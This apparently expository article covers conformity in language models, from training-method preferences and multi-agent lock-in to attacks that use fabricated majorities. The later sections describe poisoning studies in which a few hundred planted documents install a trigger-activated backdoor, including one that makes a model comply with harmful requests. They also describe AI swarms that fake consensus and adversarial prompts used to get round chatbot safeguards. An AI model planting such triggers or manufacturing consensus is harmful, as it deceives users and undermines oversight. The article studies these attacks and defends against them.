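The same formula helps explain why some methods remove an existing preference more easily than others. Liu and colleagues gave Llama a first stage of SFT on examples from only one party, then a second stage of training on each of the eleven mixtures. They counted a model as neutral if its agreement with Democrats was between 40 and 60 per cent. The percentages in the table are the Democratic share of the second-stage examples.

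| Second stage | After all-Republican training | After all-Democratic training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Neutral at 50%, Democratic from 60% | Neutral at 50%, Republican at 40% and below |
| DPO | Still Republican at 60%, neutral at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Still Democratic at 40%, Republican at 30% and below |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% | Neutral at 20% and below, never Republican |

SFT pulls a model towards the mix in its newest examples, wherever it started. Across a wider set of eleven starting points, a second round of SFT brought every model to an even split when the mixture was between 40 and 60 per cent. DPO instead multiplies the odds the model already has. Balanced comparisons multiply them by 1, which leaves the old preference unchanged, and the researchers observed roughly this. If a model starts with a probability of 99.9 per cent for one answer and the coefficient is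 0.1, the other answer has to win about 67 per cent of the comparisons to bring the model back to an even split. That agrees with the turning points in the table, which lie between 60 and 70 per cent.

GRPO has a different weakness. It can reward only answers that the model produces, and a model that gives one answer with 99.9 per cent probability will give it in all eight samples more than 99 per cent of the time. All eight then receive the same reward, so GRPO has no difference between them to train on. This would explain why rewarding only Democratic answers failed to move a thoroughly Republican model.

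Of the five training paths, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified the latest examples least, but it also made an earlier preference hardest to correct. On this path, four of eleven Llama models, five Qwen3 models and eight OLMo models did not reach an even split with any final mixture. When GRPO came before DPO, three Llama models, seven Qwen3 models and no OLMo models fell short. Developers who choose a method to avoid exaggerating the latest examples may therefore keep an earlier imbalance in place.

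Early training also affected how far the models followed opinions in their context. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt attributing the opposing party's answer to most people, to researchers or to nobody in particular. Averaged over the three wordings, models whose first stage of training had been one-sided switched to that answer 1 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 24 per cent for models whose first stage had been balanced. Even models that had later changed sides remained hard to sway. The average includes wordings that did not claim a majority, so it does not show how much the claimed majority contributed.

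### Passing a preference on through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher could pass on a preference when none of the training examples mentioned an opinion. As teachers, they used pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections: sentences with a missing word, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers to one collection at a time and compared the agreement scores of students whose teachers leaned in opposite directions.

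| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the students leaned the same way as their teachers. Average gaps were positive for every student, collection of tasks, pair of groups and training path. But the transfer was small, with the students' gap on covered questions between 2 and 9 per cent of the teachers'. Whether such small effects build up over repeated rounds of training is a separate question.

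The students may have learned a habit of choosing a particular number rather than an opinion. The missing-word task had two numbered options, and the teachers chose "1" from 13 to 95 per cent of the time, although it was correct for 51 per cent of the questions. A student could carry this habit over to the survey, whose options were also numbered. Liu and colleagues point out that the preference also passed through general-knowledge questions with lettered options, where teachers with opposite preferences chose each letter about equally often, and through mathematics problems with written solutions. These results rule out copying numbers from the task as the only cause. They do not show that the students learned an opinion, because the teachers' own preferences mostly reversed when the order of the options was reversed. Giving the students the survey with its options reversed would help to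 separate the two explanations, since a student that had learned an opinion should keep choosing the same side.

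## How majority-following can lock a group into a position

The position that a group of copies of a model agrees on depends on how the copies respond to each other, as well as on any leaning the model acquired in training. De Marzo's first experiments avoided such leanings by using meaningless letters. In a later study of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues included them to test what happens when the majority opposes the model's own leaning. Some groups settled and stayed on a position that they never reached when they started evenly split.

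### Adding a leaning to the adoption curve

Each group had 50 agents running on the same model. Most of the opinion pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, but six had no political meaning, such as cats and dogs. As in the experiment with letters, one randomly chosen agent at a time read a list of the others' opinions and chose its own. If its reply matched neither option, it kept its old opinion.

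For almost every model and pair, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

As before, m is the share of agents for the first opinion minus the share against it, and β is the majority force. The new number, h, is the intrinsic bias, which has the same units as m and shifts the S-curve sideways. When h is 0.2, the model responds to an even split as an unbiased model would to a 60 per cent majority for the first opinion, and it is undecided when 40 per cent of the group hold that opinion.

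The researchers estimated h from these group prompts, so it measures how a model leans when the other agents are evenly divided. The model may answer differently when asked alone.

### Two resting places for the same group

A is the preferred opinion and B is its rival. When the program updates an agent, A's share of the group tends to rise if the chance of choosing A is higher than that share, and to fall if it is lower. The group settles where the two are equal. The table shows the chance of choosing A for a model with β = 2 and either a weak or a stronger leaning.

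| Share of the group holding A | Chance of choosing A, h = 0.1 | Chance of choosing A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| 35% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| 45% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

With the weak leaning, if 20 per cent of a group starts at A, that share falls, because updated agents choose A only 12 per cent of the time. The next agents then see an even larger majority for B and choose A less often still. The decline stops at about 3.5 per cent, where the few agents who choose A regardless replace those who leave it. If the group starts at 45 per cent, updated agents choose A half the time, so the share rises, and it ends at about 99 per cent. The dividing point is just under 40 per cent, so two groups of identical agents can settle on different options if one starts above it and the other below.

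With the stronger leaning, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's share whenever A is in the minority. So a group recovers from any starting point, but slowly when A's share is around 10 to 20 per cent, because the chance of choosing A is then only slightly higher than that share.

Gemma 3 27B produced both patterns. On "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When only 30 per cent started with that opinion, some of the 25 runs ended on each side, and when 10 per cent did, nearly all ended on biological sex classification. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, every run ended on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B always recovered on the gender question too, so the trap depends on the model as well as the topic.

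Physicists call such a trapped position metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually choose A by chance at about the same time to carry the group past the dividing point. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, I calculate from the formula that a trapped group of 10 would escape after about 80 updates per agent on average, but a group of 50 would need about 45,000. The average wait grows roughly exponentially with group size.

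### How large a leaning the majority can override

The exact limit on h follows from the condition for a resting point, m = tanh[β(m + h)]. The right-hand side, plotted against m, is an S-curve, and the left-hand side is a diagonal line. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal, so they meet only once. If β is above 1 and h is small, they meet three times, at the two resting places and at the dividing point between them.

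Increasing h raises the curve on the side where B has the majority. The trapped position and the dividing point move towards each other and finally merge, when the curve only touches the diagonal. At that moment the two have the same slope. The diagonal's slope is 1, and the curve's slope at a resting point is β(1 − m²), so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value of m back into the condition for a resting point gives the largest bias that still allows a trap:

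h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

Here arctanh is the inverse of tanh. When β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

| β | Largest h that allows a trap | Chance of choosing A at an even split, at that h | Smallest majority for B that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% | 91% |

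The third column shows the limits of testing a model with evenly divided peers. With β = 3, a model might choose A more than nine times out of ten in such a test and still belong to a group stuck on B.

The pairs inside this boundary are the ones counted earlier, about 30 per cent of the total for GPT-5 mini and more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. To check the prediction, the researchers chose 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95 per cent of the group on the side the model leaned against. Groups with pairs inside the boundary tended to stay on that side, while those with pairs outside it moved back to the side the model preferred.

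This is a good test of whether group behaviour follows from single replies, because the researchers predicted outcomes for whole groups from curves measured one reply at a time. The shares are less certain, because rewording the prompt's introduction in four ways left the curves S-shaped but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

De Marzo and colleagues expect lock-in to become a bigger problem as models improve, because β has tended to be higher in more capable models. But the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models also had slightly stronger leanings (h) than the smaller ones, which works against lock-in. The evidence on group size points more clearly towards lock-in, since h tended to shrink in larger groups while β did not fall.

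### What "misaligned" means here

The researchers call a trapped group misaligned, meaning that it holds the opposite of the position it would normally reach from an even start. The position it holds need not be false or harmful. Agents that lean towards cats but get stuck on dogs would count as misaligned, as would agents that lean towards a false claim but get stuck on the truth.

They go further in their discussion and warn that such a group would depart from human values. That follows only if the model's own leaning already matched those values. For many of the political pairs, people disagree about which side matches human values.

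### Stubborn agents and dependence on the past

A group with two stable states can show hysteresis, where its present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. A steel needle, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is gone. De Marzo and colleagues tested for this by adding stubborn agents, which keep one opinion whatever the others choose, and later removing them.

On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents favoring biological sex classification joined a group of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched to that position and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The group returned to favoring renewable energy once they left, as expected for a pair outside the boundary.

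No agent remembered the stubborn agents. The list of current opinions was the only record of the past. Each agent read it before choosing an opinion, and that choice then helped keep the list as it was.

In another test, the researchers began with 30 stubborn agents for one opinion, gradually reduced them to none, added up to 30 for the other opinion, and then ran the sequence in reverse. The group changed sides abruptly, at a different point in each direction. Between those two points, the majority opinion depended on the direction of the sequence, even when the number of stubborn agents was the same.

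The formula also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, and suppose that they all support A while the ordinary agents favour B. The agents now respond to the balance of opinion in the combined list, M, instead of the balance among ordinary agents alone:

M = (m + z)/(1 + z), and the group rests where m = tanh[β(M + h)].

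As z rises, the position on B's side eventually merges with the dividing point, just as it did when h rose. The two curves have the same slope there, so β(1 − m²) = 1 + z. With β = 2 and h = 0, solving these equations together gives z ≈ 0.19, so 50 ordinary agents would need 10 stubborn ones to reach this threshold. B still has a clear majority when its position disappears, since only about 18 per cent of the ordinary agents hold A and A's share of the combined list is about 31 per cent.

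A leaning raises or lowers the threshold. The table keeps β at 2.

| The ordinary agents' own leaning | Stubborn agents per ordinary agent | Needed for a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the stubborn agents' view (h = 0.1) | 0.11 | 6 |
| None | 0.19 | 10 |
| Away from the stubborn agents' view (h = 0.1) | 0.28 | 15 |

In all three cases the new position would last after the stubborn agents left, because a bias of 0.1 is well within the limit of 0.27.

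Across models and opinion pairs, the thresholds in the simulations were close on average to those predicted by De Marzo and colleagues' formula, though individual pairs were scattered around them. With no leaning, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.10 stubborn agents per ordinary agent at β = 1.5 and 0.32 at β = 3. A strong majority force therefore makes it harder to tip a group out of whatever position it holds, including one it was pushed into. De Marzo and colleagues also say that a stubborn minority of less than 10 per cent can sometimes tip a group of 50 or more, but they associate these cases with pairs deep inside the boundary, which their formula suggests should be harder to tip.

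### Neighbours, small groups and reasons

These simulations left out several features of real groups. The agents had no memory, each saw everyone else's opinion, and reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. Memory could make any position harder to leave, since Gemini 1.5 Flash usually kept an answer that its prompt had described as its own. Reasoning could make a position easier to leave, since it roughly halved conformity to a wrong majority in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, although that study used questions with a right answer.

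In De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents sat on a square grid, and each saw only the "yes" or "no" states of its four nearest neighbours before choosing its own. In all three small open models, the model's own leaning toward one answer far outweighed the neighbours' influence. At the lowest temperature, the fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B imply that an agent surrounded by four neighbours saying "no" would still answer "yes" about 94 per cent of the time. In De Marzo's units, β is about 1.4 and h about 2. The boundary for h stays below 1 at every β, so such a group could not get stuck on "no".

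But this result may be due more to the labels than to the grid. De Marzo's group had switched to letters in their first study because models preferred "yes" so strongly. Repeating the grid experiment with balanced labels would show whether seeing only a few neighbours prevents a trap. It might help, because a patch of agents with the preferred opinion can grow at its edges on a grid, whereas a group in which everyone sees everyone has to change all at once.

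Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied smaller groups on more practical tasks. Okawa's model is essentially the same as De Marzo's, and physicists and economists had already applied it to human groups. Okawa points out that a debate usually has three to ten agents, too few for a sharp change between disagreement and consensus. Random variation blurs the change, and mixing different kinds of agents blurs it further. However, mixing models may not cancel out their leanings, because De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their nine models tended to lean the same way on the same questions.

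In one of Okawa's tasks, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed share portfolios and revised them after reading one another's proposals. At a low temperature, a modest initial preference for American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the group was less likely to exaggerate this preference. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature had little effect, but they tested only values from 0.1 to 0.5, while Okawa tested values up to 1.5. Okawa's agents also gave answers longer than a single opinion, so temperature could affect more words.

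In the most detailed of these settings, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents. The agents in each group had different personas or, for mathematics questions, different worked examples. Over eight rounds, agents in a network of friendly and unfriendly ties sent one another short messages giving an opinion and a reason. A formula that again combined a leaning with the pull of other agents predicted their next opinions well once it gave friendly and unfriendly ties separate strengths.

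Agents became more certain as they talked, but groups did not always settle on the initial majority's position. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 9B, the initial majority broke down or reversed in up to 11 or 12 per cent of groups. This does not necessarily contradict the theory of lock-in, which also predicts a reversal when a group starts on the wrong side of its dividing point. Unfriendly ties could also produce reversals.

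More importantly, on the mathematics questions, groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, and agents with the right answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong one. De Marzo's formula does not capture this, because it counts a listed opinion the same whether it is right or wrong. When agents also exchange reasons, a correct minority can influence others through its reasons as well as its size. On political statements, where no such correction was possible, majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left.

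### Groups that meet in pairs

A group can also lock itself into a position when no agent sees the majority. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses the naming game, an established model of how people come to share a word. At each step, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 meet, and each picks a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes its last five meetings but doesn't mention a wider group.

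With ten letters to choose from, three of the four models reached a shared name by about the fifteenth population round, each round covering many meetings across the group. The fourth, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Unlike De Marzo's agents, these agents had a stated reason to match their partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a spontaneous tendency to follow others.

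The study's main contribution concerns where a group's leaning comes from. When agents chose between only the letters Q and M, the researchers found no clear preference in any of the four models on the first move, when an agent had no history. Yet the groups did not choose evenly. In the counts Ashery and colleagues published with the preprint, M won all 40 runs with Llama 3 70B, all 40 with Llama 3.1 70B and 36 with Llama 2 70B. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it won 26, which could be chance.

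The bias appeared only once agents had a history to respond to. After one failed meeting, a Llama 3.1 70B agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter, whether that was M or Q. After two failures, agents no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and each agreement on M made the next more likely.

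An intrinsic bias measured from a model's first answer would therefore have been close to zero, although the group's choice was almost certain. Testing one agent alone can thus fail to predict a group's position. De Marzo's method partly avoids this problem by measuring h inside the group setting, but it treats h as fixed while the group develops, and an agent's history could change h.

Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority, the equivalent of De Marzo's stubborn agents. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to overturn the agreement.

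| Model | Size of group | To overturn M, the stronger name | To overturn Q, the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments on people found that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a group's convention, and theoretical models predict a threshold between 10 and 40 per cent. The thresholds for language models vary more widely, and for three of the models they depend on which name the group already uses. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the name Q without any committed agents, much as De Marzo's groups abandoned fossil fuels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups, which had chosen most evenly between names, needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction. These comparisons are approximate,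 because the Llama 3 70B agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and their figures come from just three runs each.

### What group size changes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the naming game to far larger groups. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every history. They then ran simulations from those probabilities without calling the model again. They used four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words.

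Interaction could strengthen agents' existing preferences, create preferences where they had none, or reverse them. For example, a single Llama 3.1 70B agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also varied between models with nearly identical first choices. Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". Flint and colleagues call such a gap between individual and group preferences misalignment, but state that it does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

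Larger groups were also more predictable. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between the words "White" and "African", but the share of runs in which the group settled on "African" rose with the number of agents.

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, these matches average out, and the slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

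This is compatible with De Marzo's finding that large groups can stay stuck on the side they don't prefer, because the two results involve different starting points. Flint and colleagues' groups start with empty memories, which resembles an even split, and De Marzo's groups also reach their preferred side from an even split. In many of the naming games, agreement on either word was stable once the group reached it. With less chance involved, a large group is more likely to reach its preferred position from a neutral start, and less likely to return to it after something has moved the group away.

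*Indirect tipping* (2026), a follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues to the 2026 study of group size, added committed minorities. It found that as groups grow, the share of committed agents needed to change the group's word first rises or falls, then levels off. The share also depends heavily on the direction of the change. In large groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. De Marzo's formula produces a milder version of the same asymmetry. With β = 2 and a bias of only 0.1, pushing a group away from its preferred side takes about two and a half times as many committed agents as pushing it back.

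## How a false majority can be used to manipulate a model

In some naming games, a few committed agents changed the whole group's word, and an attacker could supply such agents as easily as an experimenter. The case for treating majority-following as a security problem has three premises:

1. Models move towards the view that seems most common in what they read.
2. An apparent majority is cheap to fabricate.
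3. Models do not discount a fabricated majority enough.

If all three hold, whoever controls the apparent balance of views can change a model's stance. The argument also has an unstated assumption that the fabricated text reaches the model and genuine text does not outnumber it there. An attacker could try to meet this condition through a conversation, web pages that a chatbot retrieves, or training data.

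### Invented voices in a conversation

The premises are easiest to defend when the attacker can write directly into the context. In the missing-word experiment, ten lines of invented answers were enough to get Claude Opus 5.5 to choose a word it seldom chose alone. It gave those lines little more weight than it would give two independent people, so a model can follow a crowd even when it discounts the crowd heavily.

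A user who invents participants changes only the answer they receive themselves. The risk is greater when a third party can add to the context, such as by posting in a comment thread that a model will summarise or by running some of the agents in a shared group. Even then, controlling the balance of opinion may not have a lasting effect, because a group with a strong leaning returns to it once the attacker's agents leave, as De Marzo's groups did on renewable energy.

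Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a similar attack on a whole society. They describe swarms of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, coordinate with little human oversight and vary their wording. A swarm could spread a claim through separate communities and like posts that support it, creating a "synthetic consensus", the illusion that most people agree. Readers would then give too much weight to voices that only seem independent.

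In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues warn of these harms but do not measure them. They call them "conditional claims" and note that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They are mainly concerned with people, but a model that summarised such a discussion would read the same false consensus. Varied wording would also get past a filter that only removes copies. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six differently worded lines were about as persuasive as six identical ones.

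### The Pravda network

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the software puts some of the pages it finds into the model's context. Anyone who can get pages into the search results can therefore add demonstrators without having access to the conversation.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that started in 2022. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages and produce nothing original. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimates that they publish 3.6 million articles a year. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence campaigns, and the Finnish company Check First found links to the network on Wikipedia.

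Few people read the sites directly. The main English-language one averaged 955 visitors a month. This is one reason the American Sunlight Project suspects that the network is aimed at AI systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". Other campaigns may work on a similar scale, and a well-funded one can clearly produce enough pages. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites a Bloomberg report on leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate the sources that AI uses.

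It is harder to establish whether the pages change what chatbots tell people. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published tests of ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's conclusions after testing four chatbots that April.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
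|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The studies differ nearly sevenfold on false answers but much less on links. Part of the gap comes from the prompts. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then in a way meant to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. A third of the prompts were therefore adversarial, and the published average combines all three kinds. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that the adversarial prompts were more likely to produce false answers, but that the other two kinds had also produced some.

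For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, which makes it easier to answer no. They also included three broad questions on claims that mainstream media had already debunked. They ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies could have corrected some of the publicised answers.

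Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as misinformation when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's stated rules classify such answers as debunks, but they count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim and adds only a caution. Both studies started from claims already known to be false, so neither rate estimates how often ordinary users meet these falsehoods.

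### When the false page is the only page

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers to their broad questions linked to the Pravda network. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 of the 160 answers to questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if the network had broadly corrupted the chatbots, the links would have appeared for every kind of question.

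This is good evidence that chatbots link to the Pravda network but weaker evidence that the network causes their false answers, because the links and the false answers came mostly from different chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to the network. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

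A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, says in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that attackers can influence chatbots by choosing topics on which authoritative information is sparse. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. That is a fair point about intention, but a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them, and the effect on a chatbot is the same.

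In a data void, manipulation doesn't require majority-following. If the only pages on a topic are false, the false view has a 100 per cent share, and even a model that copies views in proportion to their frequency would adopt it. Where reliable pages do exist, an attacker needs more false pages to outnumber them. Reaching 60 per cent takes six false pages against four accurate ones, but 3,000 against 2,000. The attacker also has to get the false pages ranked highly, because a chatbot reads only a few of the pages available.

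For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. About three quarters of the answers debunked the claim, compared with 48 per cent in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The new test used different claims and left out the 2025 audit's hostile prompts, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The chatbots also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than conventional search engines did.

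Results were much worse for questions chosen to fall into data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief by the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. About 70 per cent of each model's answers repeated the claim, though some of these went on to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 per cent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all its answers).

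The third audit examined a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Miller (2026), who led the study at the think tank Demos, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*. Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6 per cent served the operation's aim and another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without flagging the source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, adds that 52 per cent refuted the claims. The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links across a group of sites, which made one source look like many.

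This is the clearest real example of a fabricated majority, but the study does not show that the number of sites mattered. A model might have given the same answer after reading only one. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* also objects that the researchers asked leading questions and had no good evidence that Russia built the sites to influence AI.

The closest available evidence on the balance of sources is a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, as described by NPR. It found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Such topics may also be newer or more obscure, so the balance may not be the cause. To isolate its effect, researchers could ask a chatbot the same question with the false claim on one, five or nine of its ten search results. They could separately vary how many independent sources those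 pages draw on.

### Why a hidden trigger needs so few documents

Text planted on the web can also enter the training data of later models. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false narratives would become fixed in the models, and they cite the Pravda network as a sign that such attempts have begun. The audits cannot confirm that these attempts have worked, because most of the chatbots could search the web and might have found the claims there.

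In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each pairing the trigger with gibberish.

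With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger. Success again depended far more on the number of planted examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

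The fact that 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger does not show that 250 web pages could change a model's opinion, because a hidden trigger has almost no competing examples. If the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, the planted documents make up nearly 100 per cent of the examples of what follows it, however much clean text surrounds them. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

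Training data on a familiar question contains opposing opinions, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Suppose 10,000 training documents take a side on some question and 30 per cent of them support view A.

| | 10,000 genuine documents | 200,000 genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| A's share after an attacker adds 250 documents | 31.7% | 30.1% |
| Documents needed to bring A to an even split | 4,000 | 80,000 |

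A proportional copier would hardly react to the 250 documents in either case. A conformist learner would react more strongly once the split was nearly even, but the attacker would still need enough documents to make it nearly even. An invented event that nobody else writes about may be an exception. Like a trigger, it has no competing text, so a few hundred documents might be enough to plant it. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

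The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Anthropic points out in its account of the study that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into the training data than by the number of documents.

The closest real case of shifting a model's stance through the volume of text in its training data involves governments that control their country's media. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced state-coordinated media in open training data and ran pretraining experiments on its effects. They then tested commercial models, which gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. According to NPR,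 the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

The difference between languages could partly reflect what Chinese speakers think, which is why the pretraining experiments are important. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates than the models in the original study, although a model can remember a phrase without adopting its view. This kind of majority is also hard to create, since it depends on power over a whole country's press. For well-covered political questions, then, the assumption that a false majority is easy to fabricate is the first to fail when the target is training data.

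### Defences and the premises they attack

| Defence | What it weakens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing claims to independent sources | The failure to discount a false majority | Conversations and web pages |
| Answering before seeing other views | The pull of the majority | Conversations and web pages |
| Reasoning before answering | The pull of the majority and the failure to discount it | Conversations and web pages |
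| Keeping dissenters | The pull of the majority | Groups of agents |
| Publishing reliable pages in data voids | The low cost of a majority | Web pages and training data |
| Blocking known sites | The attacker's access to the model | Web pages and training data |

The most direct way to counter a false majority is to trace claims to their origin. GDI asked Claude and Mistral whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude correctly traced several reports to one source. It reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating as fact that Russia had captured the village.

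Tracing a claim to its source can show that it has less support than it seems to have, but not that it is false. Tracing can also lead a model to reject too many claims, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that it had information was from a single wire story.

Blocking known sites is simpler but seems to achieve less. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions (10 and 13). The sample is small, but NewsGuard had predicted that blocking sites would have this problem, because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and other sites carry the same stories.

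Asking a model for its answer before it sees anyone else's makes it draw on its own knowledge first. It also creates a record, so a system could flag any answer that changed only after the model had read other people's views. Keeping the first answer visible does not reliably make a model stick to it. Doing so helped three of Ni and Zou's models resist but had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B. A model may also have no view of its own to record about an event more recent than its training data.

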